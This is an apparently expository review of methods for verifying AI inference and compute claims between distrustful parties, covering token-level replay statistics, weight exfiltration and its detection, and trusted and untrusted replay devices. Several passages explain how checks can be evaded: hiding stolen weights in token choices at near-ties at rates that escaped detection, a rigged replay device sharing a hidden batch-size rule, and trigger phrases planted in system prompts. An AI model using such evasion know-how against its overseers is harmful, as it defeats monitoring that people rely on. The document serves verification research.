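Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. They then deliberately introduced faults and measured how well the penalties separated faulty batches of tokens from honest ones. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs from both A100 and H200 GPUs. Each figure is the probability that a random faulty batch scores worse than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

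| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | 0.92 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The verifier would soon catch a provider who compresses the model to save money, but it could not distinguish a small change of temperature from noise. This noise comes largely from the hardware. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider and split the work among GPUs in the same way, it could detect even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens. When the verifier used an H200, an honest provider using an A100 had an average penalty of 0.02, the same as a provider using an H200 that stored its intermediate results in 8 bits.

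A simpler statistic, the average improbability of the tokens, catches the temperature change and needs no seed, but a cheater can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the honest model's, this test did little better than guessing, while DiFR still worked.

They also developed a version that compares intermediate results, which the provider sends in compressed form. It detects 4-bit weights from just two tokens. However, it shows only that the provider ran the right model on the text, not where the text came from. To check both the model and the source of the text, they recommend using the two versions together.

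The strongest practical argument for accepting approximate matches comes from a small survey of five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature 0, where the seed has no effect, and replayed the answers on their own machine. Groq scored close to the unmodified model, although no customer could have checked it by exact replay on a GPU because Groq designs its own chips. SiliconFlow scored like the 8-bit version it advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra scored worse, but probably in large part because they used an older prompt template. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but not what differs or whether anyone meant to cheat.

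DiFR treats a different GPU or a different degree of tensor parallelism as honest variation. This suits customers, who care about the quality of the answer, but an inspector can't use DiFR to learn how many chips took part or how many requests they were handling.

### How much can hide within the tolerance

A prover who knows that the verifier will accept small deviations can use them to send messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an intruder who has taken over an AI company's server and wants to steal the model's weights. The server has to send answers to customers, so the intruder can hide data in the choice of words. If "big" and "large" both fit, "big" can stand for 0 and "large" for 1. An accomplice who poses as a customer collects the answers and decodes them.

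In the proposed defense, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and replays a random sample on a separate server. With the seed fixed, usually only one token is acceptable at each position, but there may be two or more where tokens were nearly tied and rounding could have changed which one was chosen. If *N* tokens are acceptable, the intruder's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, which is 0 bits for one token and 1 bit for two. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on the amount of data that any method could hide.

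Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of tokens were at such branching points. With two options at each, an intruder could send at most about 0.02 bits per token. Without any check, the intruder could choose any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 and send about 17 bits per token. In their full test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the defense cut the data an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent of the undefended amount. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the main text.

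These figures assume that the log and the replay server are secure, that the intruder cannot predict which answers the company will check, and that no data leaves by another route. The 2 percent figure comes from ordinary conversations, but an accomplice could send prompts designed to produce more near-ties. The paper leaves open how much this would help.

Turning the limit into a working alarm is hard. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that in honest runs of four models, only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed from the replay, but 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one such token. They also tested an alarm, based on Rinberg and colleagues' method, triggered by the first token that is both unlikely under the seed and outside the model's top choices. Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, it went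 off in every honest series of 250 answers and in none of the series with the attack.

The paper's own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when serious mismatches occur more often than in honest traffic, and otherwise falls or stays the same. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. This threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 percent, as long as the traffic still resembles the honest sample used for calibration. The method caught the intruder that lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

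An intruder who knows the seed can find the near-ties and hide data only there. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught this intruder every time on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest runs produce more mismatches, they never caught the intruder within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

### Whether a small leak is acceptable

Cankaya objects that statistical checks can limit a hidden channel but "cannot close it entirely". At 0.030 bits per token, an intruder could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers as long as those in that last experiment. Requiring an exact match would leave only one acceptable token at each position, so a prover who cannot pick the seed would have no way to hide a message in the choice of tokens. A prover who can pick the seed could try different ones until an answer contained the right hidden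 bits.

The same leak is a slow way to steal a whole model. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking one terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens. Cankaya cites a figure of about 2 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter's traffic, so the theft would take more than four months of everything the service handles. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting months or years may not matter, since the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such checks can slow the theft of weights enough to be useful but cannot protect small secrets.

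The counter-argument is convincing for stolen weights, because their size makes them harder to smuggle out. It does not apply to hidden computation, because the limit covers only what leaves the server in its answers, not what else the chips compute. The fifth request in the batch would shift the other four answers by no more than rounding does in an honest run, so a tolerance check would pass them all.

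## Whose device should do the replay?

A verifier who wants to find the hidden fifth request needs an exact match, and the obvious way to get one is to run the replay on the prover's kind of system. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, admits that using the prover's own technology to catch the prover's lies looks unreliable. But a machine that the verifier brings along worries the prover just as much. The dilemma rests on three premises:

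1. To match the prover's output in every bit, a replay needs the prover's kind of system.
2. The verifier cannot rule out that the prover, or a government behind it, has altered such a system to give false answers.
3. If the verifier supplies its own machine instead, the prover cannot rule out that this machine secretly sends out what it sees.

Some of the premises are firmer than others. Researchers have begun to imitate one chip's rounding on another, which would remove the first premise. The second depends on who designed the chip. An American agency checking a Chinese company's work on NVIDIA GPUs can buy the same GPU from an American company, so it has less to fear from the hardware than a Chinese agency checking an American company. The third almost always holds, because nobody can rerun a language model without its weights and the customer's prompt.

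### A false match and a leaked secret

A trusted replay device is one the verifier trusts, usually because the verifier built it. An untrusted replay device is a copy of the prover's hardware and software. It can reproduce the prover's numbers exactly, but it may contain hidden functions that serve the prover.

A verifier who uses an untrusted device risks a false match. Suppose again that a cheaper model answered request 7. An honest copy of the provider's system would expose this, but a rigged copy that receives the whole record, including the claimed answer, can skip the calculation and send that answer back. Cankaya's working paper therefore proposes giving such a device only the inputs, so that it has to do the calculation to produce a match. This works only if the prover cannot get the answer to the device in some other way. The prover writes the record after it knows the answer, so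 if the record includes the text of other requests in the batch, the prover could invent a request and hide a coded copy of the answer in it.

A trusted device could leak the prover's secrets, because it has to hold the model, the code and the customer's text, and the prover did not build it. The weights have some protection because they are so large. A hidden transmission of 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to send a trillion 8-bit weights. But a description of a new training method may fit on a few pages, which the same transmission could send in minutes. A verifier's device could also falsely report a mismatch, but the prover can rerun the same record and contest the result.

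| Replay device | Exact match | Risk of a false match | Risk of a leaked secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted by the verifier only | Usually not possible | Low | High, for the prover |
| Trusted by the prover only | Possible | High, for the verifier | Low |
| Trusted by both | Possible if it has the prover's arithmetic | Low | Low |

### Reading the program or only checking its traffic

In July 2026, a critic of Plan A pointed out that the value of its replay check depends on who trusts the replay machine, because that determines how much the verifier can learn about the program.

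If the replay runs on hardware that the verifier trusts, the verifier can read the program, including the weights, the kernels and the sequence of operations. If a supposed chat service contains code that updates the weights, the verifier may find it. The prover might disguise the code, and training methods may change, so reading the program does not always reveal its purpose. The prover also has to put its algorithms and its customers' conversations on a machine that the other side built.

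If the replay runs on hardware that the verifier does not trust, the prover's secrets stay on the prover's side. The verifier receives hashes and can check only what is visible from outside, such as the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computation between them. For example, it might learn that two megabytes of input produced forty kilobytes of output, and that a second run gave the same result. That would fit a long conversation, but it might also fit one piece of an unfamiliar training method.

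Even then, both sides depend on the device that computes the hashes. A prover who controlled it could hash invented traffic, and a verifier who controlled it could hide stolen data in its messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes using optical fiber splitters, simple glass parts that divide a beam of light and contain no transistors. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, while a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that processor sends. The prover recalculates the hashes and would notice any extra data. The two parties can check each other because every correctly working chip computes the same hash from the same data. Neural network outputs can differ between chips, so this method cannot simply replace the replay device.

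A contributor to Plan A replied to the critic that the plan includes an approved list of inference programs and model weights, so the verifier would only have to confirm that a program is on the list, not work out what arbitrary code is for. The contributor added that only the verifier would need to trust the replay device. The contributor agreed that leaks could be a problem, especially in versions of the plan that keep more information secret than the default version does. Under the default version, most of this information would be open anyway. It remained unclear how far the prover could limit hidden transmissions from the verifier's device.

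An approved list makes the routine check much simpler, but somebody still has to examine each model before it goes on the list. Cankaya's working paper likewise says that comparing a model with the list is mechanical, while deciding whether to admit a new one takes judgment. The list also works best on trusted hardware. The Plan A contributor was enthusiastic about untrusted replay but did not see how it could confirm that the prover had used the approved weights, and suggested periodic memory wipes and limits on network traffic as a fallback.

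### A chip that both sides trust

A single machine that both sides trusted would end the dilemma. Nuclear arms control researchers have looked for one since the late 1980s. To confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, an inspector can measure its radiation, but the measurements reveal how the weapon works. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements but shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

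MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, say that both parties have to trust such a device. According to Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, the country that owns the warhead must be sure that no side channel leaks the design, and the inspector must be sure that no hidden switch lets the owner turn a "fail" into a "pass". These are again the risks of a leaked secret and a false match. The two requirements conflict, because the inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, when it has already handled the secrets.

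Kütt and Glaser reviewed the existing systems and found none that met both needs. Designers kept calling for simplicity but built complicated machines. One American prototype used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. The US energy and defense departments were funding expert groups on the problem by the late 1990s, according to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018). More than twenty years after an early American prototype called TRIS, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still lists each party's trust in the measuring system as a major challenge.

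Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, whose 1970s processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists and engineers have mapped all of them. A backdoor is also implausible, because the chip's designers could not have planned for a warhead inspection system that nobody had yet specified. In 150 measurements of each, the machine clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little cesium added. Each measurement took two to three minutes.

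This approach cannot be scaled up to language models. The 6502 runs at about a million clock cycles per second. Even if it could do one multiplication or addition per cycle, which is far faster than it really is, it would need more than four hours to produce each token from a model with 8 billion weights. Modern processors have billions of transistors, and nobody outside the manufacturer has mapped them. Old or very simple chips could at most do small jobs around the replay, such as comparing two results.

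*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for checking that a factory has made a modern chip as its designers intended. It concludes that no single method gives enough protection and recommends combining several. An attacker can tamper with a chip at many stages. A ready-made circuit block bought from another company may contain a hidden function, a factory can alter the doping (the traces of other elements that make silicon conduct), and someone can swap the piece of silicon inside a finished package. No later update can repair any of this tampering, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues note.

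Altered doping is probably easier to detect than Cankaya suggests in describing it as nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites both the 2013 paper that introduced the attack and a 2014 paper on reverse-engineering circuits hidden in this way. A laboratory that takes a chip apart may well find the change. But examining that chip doesn't prove that the one in the replay machine is unaltered, and an inspector would have to know which of billions of transistors to look at.

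Some arms-control researchers have responded by removing the electronics. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a passive sensor whose material makes the recorded data trustworthy. The sensor was designed this way because attackers can manipulate hardware below the level of transistors and extract cryptographic keys. The glass splitters follow the same idea. This approach suits sensors and cables, but a passive device can't do a replay, which requires calculation.

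### Trusting the manufacturer instead

Many processors can already prove what software they are running. Educated Guesswork's *Do you know what your computer is running?* uses video streaming to introduce the problem. A streaming service wants to show a film on a customer's device without letting the customer copy it, so it needs evidence that the device is running approved software, even though the customer controls it.

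A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, provides such evidence. It is a protected part of a processor that hides a program and its data from the machine's owner. In a procedure called attestation, the chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement containing the hash of the running program. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An enclave on the prover's model of GPU looks like an ideal replay device, since it would produce the right digits, hide the data and identify the program.

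However, the signature can be trusted only if the manufacturer builds the chip as it says and nobody obtains the key, either from the factory or by attacking the chip. Anyone with the key could sign statements about programs that never ran. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that NVIDIA had not given such keys to an American data center or to the US government. According to Cankaya's working paper, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Researchers have also repeatedly broken enclaves. Trusting the chip's maker may be reasonable for a customer who mainly fears a dishonest cloud company, but between hostile states it reintroduces the second premise in another form.

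FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is meant to shrink the part that everyone has to trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a small processor with a published design next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows any tampering with either. This guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip's work and confirm that it follows agreed rules. In the strongest version, all data entering and leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which could, for instance, replace the network card. The verifier then has to trust only the guarantee processor and the enclosure, not the inside of the AI chip.

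Publishing the guarantee processor's design lets others check whether the designer hid something in it, but not whether the factory followed it, so the processor has the same problem as any jointly trusted chip, on a smaller scale. Building it into AI chips also requires their manufacturers' help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could separate the two more easily. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, but Plan A's critic saw little progress on it by mid-2026.

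### Proofs instead of a second machine

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check a claim without a replay device that sees the prover's data. The prover runs a computation *C* on a public input *x*, such as a prompt, and private numbers *w*, such as the model's weights, and gets the output *y*. The proof is a file showing that the prover knows numbers *w* for which *C(x, w) = y*, without revealing anything else about them. If the prover has committed to its weights beforehand, the proof can also show that the prover used those weights.

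To create the proof, software translates the computation into a long list of equations, called a circuit. A correct computation satisfies all of them, and cryptography lets the verifier check this on its own computer with far less work than the computation itself. The secrets never leave the prover, although most existing systems do reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, because the equations depend on it. A proof covers only the input and output it names, so the verifier still needs network taps or similar evidence to know that these were the real ones.

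The usual objection to such methods is the amount of computation they need. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification*, a proposal from a Washington think tank, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI and recommends building verification into chips instead. One of the fastest systems, zkLLM, needs about 803 GPU-seconds, or 13 minutes on one GPU, to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In a small test by Plan A's critic, proving a single output token took over a million times as long as the original pass. The test used tiny models but proved the chip's exact floating-point arithmetic, following rounding rules published by Badash and colleagues. zkLLM proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic.

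But the prover only has to prove a random sample of its committed records, as with replay. In a working paper, Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the GPUs were dedicated to producing zkLLM proofs, they could prove about 10,800 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, a verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests were false. That limit is useful for 0.05 percent of the hardware, but it would still allow almost five million false requests a day.

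These figures are for a small model. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya assumes that a proof needs only ten times the resources, because zkLLM's resource use grew that slowly in its tests. This is optimistic, since a prover has to process every weight at least once and the larger model has a hundred times as many.

The critic made a similar argument from the claim that proving a token takes a million times as much computation as generating it. A data center that uses 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs can then prove one token in a billion. A cheater could expect to send about a billion false tokens before a check caught one. At 17 bits per token, those tokens would carry about two gigabytes, far less than the size of a large model's weights.

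The Plan A contributor at first accepted this, but after consulting specialists objected that a token's proof must also cover all the text before it, because the token depends on that text. With 10,000 tokens of context, each proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation, and the data center can prove only one token in ten trillion. The same cheater could then send some twenty terabytes, enough for several large models. Proving a whole conversation in a single prefill pass would spread the computation over many tokens, but prefill and decode use different kernels and give slightly different numbers. The specialists said better solutions were on the way.

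Whole-number arithmetic makes proofs faster, but it means the chip's results can again be checked only approximately. In the critic's test it was about ten times faster, but its results differed enough from the chip's that a dishonest prover could hide about 0.3 bits of data per token. That is ten times the rate at which the intruder in Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' experiment escaped detection. Such a proof also cannot reveal the fifth request in a batch, because the proven computation omits the rounding that would expose it.

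Mistakes in the circuit are another danger. Suppose a circuit is meant to prove that 17 divided by 5 gives 3. It can require that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. If the programmer forgets the second condition, a cheater can also "prove" that the answer is 1, with a remainder of 12. The verifier gets no warning, because the cryptography still works correctly. Researchers have found such gaps in real proof systems, and a circuit for a large language model has many places where they could occur.

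*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the developer replay training steps on its own GPUs. The chips would hash selected intermediate results during training. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that a random selection of the arithmetic agrees with the stored hashes. The proof would cover the GPU's real floating-point operations and keep the model architecture secret.

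They estimate that this would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, while Baker and colleagues had reported a 500,000-fold overhead. The lower figure covers making the training repeatable and storing the hashes, but not producing the proofs, so the two are not directly comparable. The design is still only a proposal. Its inventors expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months and list thirteen unsolved problems. Their first version does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many leading models depend on both. Cankaya's working paper describes zero-knowledge proofs as a possible successor to replay and proposes using replay until they are ready.

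### What a solution has to provide

*Catching misreporting about ML hardware use by turning noise* asks how a verifier can trust a replay device that matches the prover's hardware, and answers, "You don't." It proposes to pair an untrusted exact device with a trusted imprecise one. The dilemma sets these requirements for that design and for any rival to it:

- The replay reproduces the prover's numbers in every bit, so that the prover cannot hide anything within a tolerance.
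- The verdict comes from a device that the verifier trusts. An untrusted device may do the heavy calculation, but it must not learn the claimed output in any form before it has produced its own.
- The verifier can confirm which program ran, or at least that the program is on an agreed list.
- The prover can see everything that goes out to the verifier and can block anything beyond the agreed verdict.
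- The prover can contest a mismatch without handing its secrets to the verifier.
- The system works with chips that are already in data centers. Cankaya's working paper aims for installation within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

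## Pairing a trusted imprecise device with an untrusted exact one

Cankaya's design replays the same claimed computation on two devices. The trusted replay device (TRD) checks whether the claimed output is roughly right. The untrusted replay device (URD), a copy of the prover's system, must reproduce that output bit for bit. The URD never receives the claimed output, so it cannot just send it back.

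Each device makes up for a weakness of the other. The TRD cannot detect a hidden request in the batch, and a rigged URD might confirm that a model requiring little compute was one requiring much more.

### One replay, step by step

The replay starts once the prover has supplied a challenged record that matches its hash. Suppose the record describes one request to a language model. The inputs are the program, weights, prompt, random seed and batch size at each pass. The output is a 300-token answer and the hash of one late intermediate result.

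1. The TRD runs the program on the claimed inputs and compares its results with the claimed output, allowing for the usual difference between chips. If the gap is too large, the claim fails.
2. If the claim passes, the inputs go on to the URD through a controlled channel. The answer and the hash stay behind.
3. The URD runs the program and sends back its output.
4. A device outside the URD compares this output with the claim, bit by bit.
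5. The verifier learns the verdict. The record and the outputs of both devices stay at the site.

In Cankaya's original version, a network tap on the URD's cable forwards the inputs and makes the comparison. Cankaya also wants the TRD to narrow the ways anyone could attack or signal to the URD. For instance, a record that names one model but contains the output of another would fail before any of it reached the URD.

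The TRD should receive the answer's recorded tokens one pass at a time, so that it stays on the same text. The URD doesn't need them, since an exact copy of the prover's system picks the same tokens by itself. Cankaya's example withholds an intermediate result and doesn't settle whether the URD may see the tokens, but withholding them is safer. A prover can hide data where candidate tokens nearly tie, and a rigged URD that had the recorded tokens could adjust its numbers at every near-tie so that the recorded token ranked first.

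The URD must reproduce the prover's setup as it was when the request ran, so someone has to archive each software version for as long as the verifier may ask about it. A reader of Cankaya's working paper objected that exact replay requires the framework, mathematical libraries, compiler and every custom kernel to all be repeatable at once, and that any update can silently break it. Cankaya replied that inference programs normally give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Copying the whole system also lets the verifier reproduce the rounding in the prover's kernels without having to understand them.

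### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the TRD's results are typically a distance of 0.50 from the prover's when the prover's claim is true, and the verifier accepts any distance up to 0.60. The figures in this example are invented, but the pattern follows Cankaya's measurements. In each record, the prover declares a large model and a batch of four requests.

| What really happened | Distance found by the TRD | URD's output | Result |
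|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.50 | Matches | Accepted |
| A cheaper model answered | 9.40 | Does not match | Rejected |
| The batch held five requests | 0.52 | Does not match | Rejected |
| A cheaper model answered, and the URD is rigged to confirm it | 9.40 | Matches | Rejected |
| The batch held five requests, and the URD is rigged to confirm it | 0.52 | Matches | Wrongly accepted |

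A verifier with only a TRD would accept the batch of five, because 0.52 is well within the range of honest results. A verifier with only a URD would catch the batch of five if the device were an honest copy, but a rigged copy could make it accept the model that needs less compute. With both devices, the verifier rejects every false claim in the table except the last.

Cankaya lists three possible explanations for cases where the TRD accepts a claim but the URD's output does not match: the prover recorded the wrong settings, the equipment failed, or the work was not what the prover claimed. An investigator can rerun the URD with other settings. In the third row, a batch size of five would give a match.

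It is more alarming when the TRD's result differs greatly from the prover's and the URD's result then matches the prover's exactly. Random faults do not make thousands of numbers agree in every bit, so either the TRD is wrong, or the URD and the prover's original machine produced the same false answer.

### Why the URD must not receive the answer

Cankaya argues that if a rigged device does not have the claimed output, "the only way to pass is to compute correctly". In computer security, withholding information this way is often called blinding, as in a medical trial where patients do not know which treatment they received.

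Cankaya does not list the conditions under which the argument holds, but it needs at least these:

- The claimed output does not reach the URD in any form, including a coded one.
- Nobody outside can send the URD a message during the replay.
- The prover has not built a rule into the URD that makes it produce the same false output as the original machine.

The output must also be hard to guess. A rigged URD could often guess a one-word answer, but an intermediate result may contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Even if the URD could narrow each number to two neighboring values, 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations would remain. The comparing device should receive the numbers themselves and compute the hash, because if the URD could return a hash, an accomplice would need to secretly send the URD only 256 bits instead of 65,536.

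The prover could realistically send a message from outside, because it learns which record the verifier has challenged and can transmit the matching answer at that moment. For whole data centers, Cankaya considers it much more realistic to push hidden transmissions below kilobits per second than to stop them completely. This would not be enough for the URD, because even at 1,000 bits per second, all 65,536 bits would arrive in about 66 seconds.

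The room that holds the replay devices can have much stronger protection, since Cankaya estimates that it may contain as few as three server racks. Its shielding is mainly meant to keep the prover's secrets from leaking to the verifier, but the same walls and filters also weaken incoming signals. The URD could also store answers it received during an earlier replay. Clearing its memory each time removes them, unless the chip has storage the verifier does not know about.

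### Messages hidden in the inputs

The prover writes or chooses many of the inputs that the URD has to receive. A reader commenting on the working paper suspected that the design leaves the prover too much control over things such as the batching scheme, and that the prover could exploit this.

The easiest place to hide something is in an invented request in the same batch. The verifier can prevent this by replacing the other requests with its own filler text. The other requests' contents don't affect the challenged request's result, so the URD should still produce the right bits as long as the batch size and the lengths are correct. To check all four requests in a batch, the verifier has to run the batch four times with different filler.

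The prompt of the challenged request is harder to use for this. If a network tap hashes the prompt when it arrives, the prover has to commit to the prompt before the answer exists. A prover could work out an answer beforehand and add a coded copy of it to the prompt, but the longer prompt would produce different numbers, so the copy would no longer be correct.

The prover has more freedom with settings that it records afterwards. Some neighboring batch sizes give the same bits, so the prover can record either one for that pass without causing a mismatch. Over a 300-token answer, these choices could carry up to about 300 bits. That is enough to encode a hash but far too little for the full intermediate result, which is another reason to make the URD return the numbers rather than a hash. The prover could also commit to each batch size during the pass, before it has the final result to encode.

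These measures can keep the answer itself from reaching the URD, but a rigged URD may need only a hint. For example, the prover could arrange in advance that a certain phrase in the prompt means "run this with a batch size of five, whatever the record declares". The phrase carries a single bit, and the URD calculates the rest. The prover does not have to pose as a customer, because it writes the hidden instructions that many services place before each conversation. It can insert the phrase there before the request runs, so hashing the prompt on arrival makes no difference.

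No filter is likely to remove every such hint. In Part III of his series, Cankaya says his design does not solve the problem of hidden messages in incoming traffic, because it is difficult to rewrite a user's prompt without changing its meaning or harming the service. In a replay, the verifier cannot reword the prompt at all, because even a harmless change would alter the output bits of an honest claim. The verifier therefore has to assume that hints can get through, and has to limit what a rigged URD can do with them.

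### Two machines with the same hidden rule

An exact match shows that the URD did the same calculation as the prover's original machine, but not that this was the calculation in the record. If both machines contain the same hidden rule, they can produce the same false output without communicating.

Suppose the original machine and the URD both round a model's weights to 4 bits whenever a program specifies 16. The original machine then serves a model that takes fewer resources to run than the one the prover claims. The URD receives the 16-bit weights, rounds them in the same way and reproduces the claimed output exactly. Blinding cannot prevent this, because the URD can derive everything it needs from the honest inputs.

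The TRD has no such rule, so it runs the model with 16-bit weights and finds a large difference. It would also expose any other rule that changes the mathematics and not just the rounding. The rough check therefore removes the most obvious reasons for rigging a URD.

A rule about batch size is more dangerous. Suppose the original machine runs five requests whenever the record declares four, and the URD follows the rule "add one to the declared batch size". The URD can fill the extra place with anything. Its bits match the original machine's, and the difference that reaches the TRD is about the same as for an honest batch, so both devices accept the claim, as in the last row of the table. A rule for splitting each matrix multiplication among several GPUs would work the same way.

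This arrangement is weak against changes that only affect rounding, because the verifier relies entirely on the URD to catch them, and a rule shared with the original device corrupts the URD. Cankaya does not work through this case. His argument for blinding is sound against a URD that has to invent a match during the replay, but it doesn't cover one built to make the same mistake as the original.

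The verifier can make such a rule hard to build and risky to use. The rule would be easiest to put in software, for example in the part of a matrix library that chooses a kernel based on batch size. But the verifier can insist on loading the URD with software it has examined, or with the chip manufacturer's public release. The rule would then have to be in the chip or its built-in firmware, which is hard to arrange without power over the chip's designer.

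A rule that is always active also fails as soon as anyone runs the same record on an honest chip of the same model. The verifier could get one from a third country or buy one through a company unknown to the prover. It would need the chip only occasionally, to run a few hundred requests of its own and record the exact results. It could later mix these requests with the real challenges. A URD that always adds one to the batch size would fail these tests whenever the extra request changes the bits. The verifier could also imitate the prover's arithmetic on a trusted processor.

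The prover could avoid the test requests by activating the rule only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. But it would have to put the phrase in every false record before the request runs. Those records remain as evidence, and an honest chip could expose any of them years later. Cankaya makes a similar point about the software that screens records for forbidden uses. Auditors can recheck old records with newer programs, so a cheater has to anticipate what those programs will find.

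Without a hint or a permanent rule, a rigged URD can only guess. If the true batch size could be any of ten values, each producing different bits, a blind guess would fail nine times out of ten, which would be too risky for a covert adversary.

The remaining loophole is technically narrow, but a prover could still use it to hide a lot of work. For example, one undeclared request in a batch of five accounts for a fifth of the tokens the chip produces. The prover would still have to get the results out of the data center, where network taps record outgoing traffic.

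The URD helps most against a prover that hides those results in its declared answers. A TRD alone must accept either token at a near-tie, so a prover can slowly send a message through its choice of tokens. The URD allows no such choice. It could reproduce the prover's choices only if it had the message, and the result of a secret computation is not among its inputs. A message already in a customer's prompt would have come from outside, so the prover would not need to smuggle it out.

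The exception is information that the URD can find in its own inputs, especially the model's weights. If a chip's designer had built a rule into every chip to leak the weights bit by bit at near-ties, the URD would follow the same rule and confirm each leaked token. This endangers the model's owner more than the verifier.

### From a network tap to an instructor

In the original design, the network tap that compared the outputs handled the prover's secrets and also determined the verdict, so both sides had to trust it. In Part III, Cankaya removes this tap and lets the TRD control the URD directly. The TRD forwards the inputs, receives the URD's output and makes the comparison. Simple glass splitters let the prover see every bit that the TRD sends to the verifier, so the prover no longer has to trust the TRD either.

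This removes a device that nobody knew how to build, but it gives the TRD more to do. The TRD holds the claimed answer, controls the only cable to the URD, and has to run a large program on data that the prover supplied. A prover could design a record that exploits a bug in the TRD's software, much as a malicious document can take over an office computer. The TRD might then pass the answer to the URD or falsely report a match.

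Cankaya's working paper of June 2026 divides the work between a small, simple device called the instructor, which makes the decisions that matter for security, and a powerful device called the executor, which does the heavy calculation. The instructor compares bits, manages memory, reads file headers and checks that both parties have signed a piece of code before it runs. These tasks are simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit follows its specification. The instructor could be an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture, though Cankaya thinks it might have to be custom-made. The executor can be an ordinary AI chip.

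Like the URD, the executor receives a claim's inputs but not its output. The arrangement also works when a verifier has good reason to trust its own supplier but worries about software attacks. Modern AI chips run millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct, and the instructor limits the harm if an attacker takes over a chip.

Cankaya points to *TrustGuard* as the closest existing system. It places a small device, the sentry, between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases an output only if the results agree. Its designers tested it in simulation and built an FPGA prototype from only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The sentry can be so small because most of a general-purpose processor's complexity lies in fetching and scheduling instructions and managing memory, not in the arithmetic. Running a language model is mostly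 arithmetic, so a sentry that repeated all of it would have to be about as powerful as the AI chip. The instructor avoids this by comparing only the final results, which is why it depends on blinding.

An instructor with only an untrusted executor has no rough check on its results. If the executor and the prover's machine both replaced the declared model with one that needs less compute, the instructor would see a perfect match. The verifier still needs a second calculation from a device that doesn't share the hidden rule for swapping models.

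In the full architecture, Cankaya recommends at least three separate clusters at the replay site, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each has its own instructor and executor. Splitters feed the same inputs to all the clusters, and no result leaves unless they agree. The clusters should come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible, because a common flaw could affect all of them at once. *SAFER PATH*, an earlier design that Cankaya cites, also had a small trusted device distribute work among untrusted processors. Its security depended on using different kinds of processors, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so a hidden function in one core would have been in all of them.

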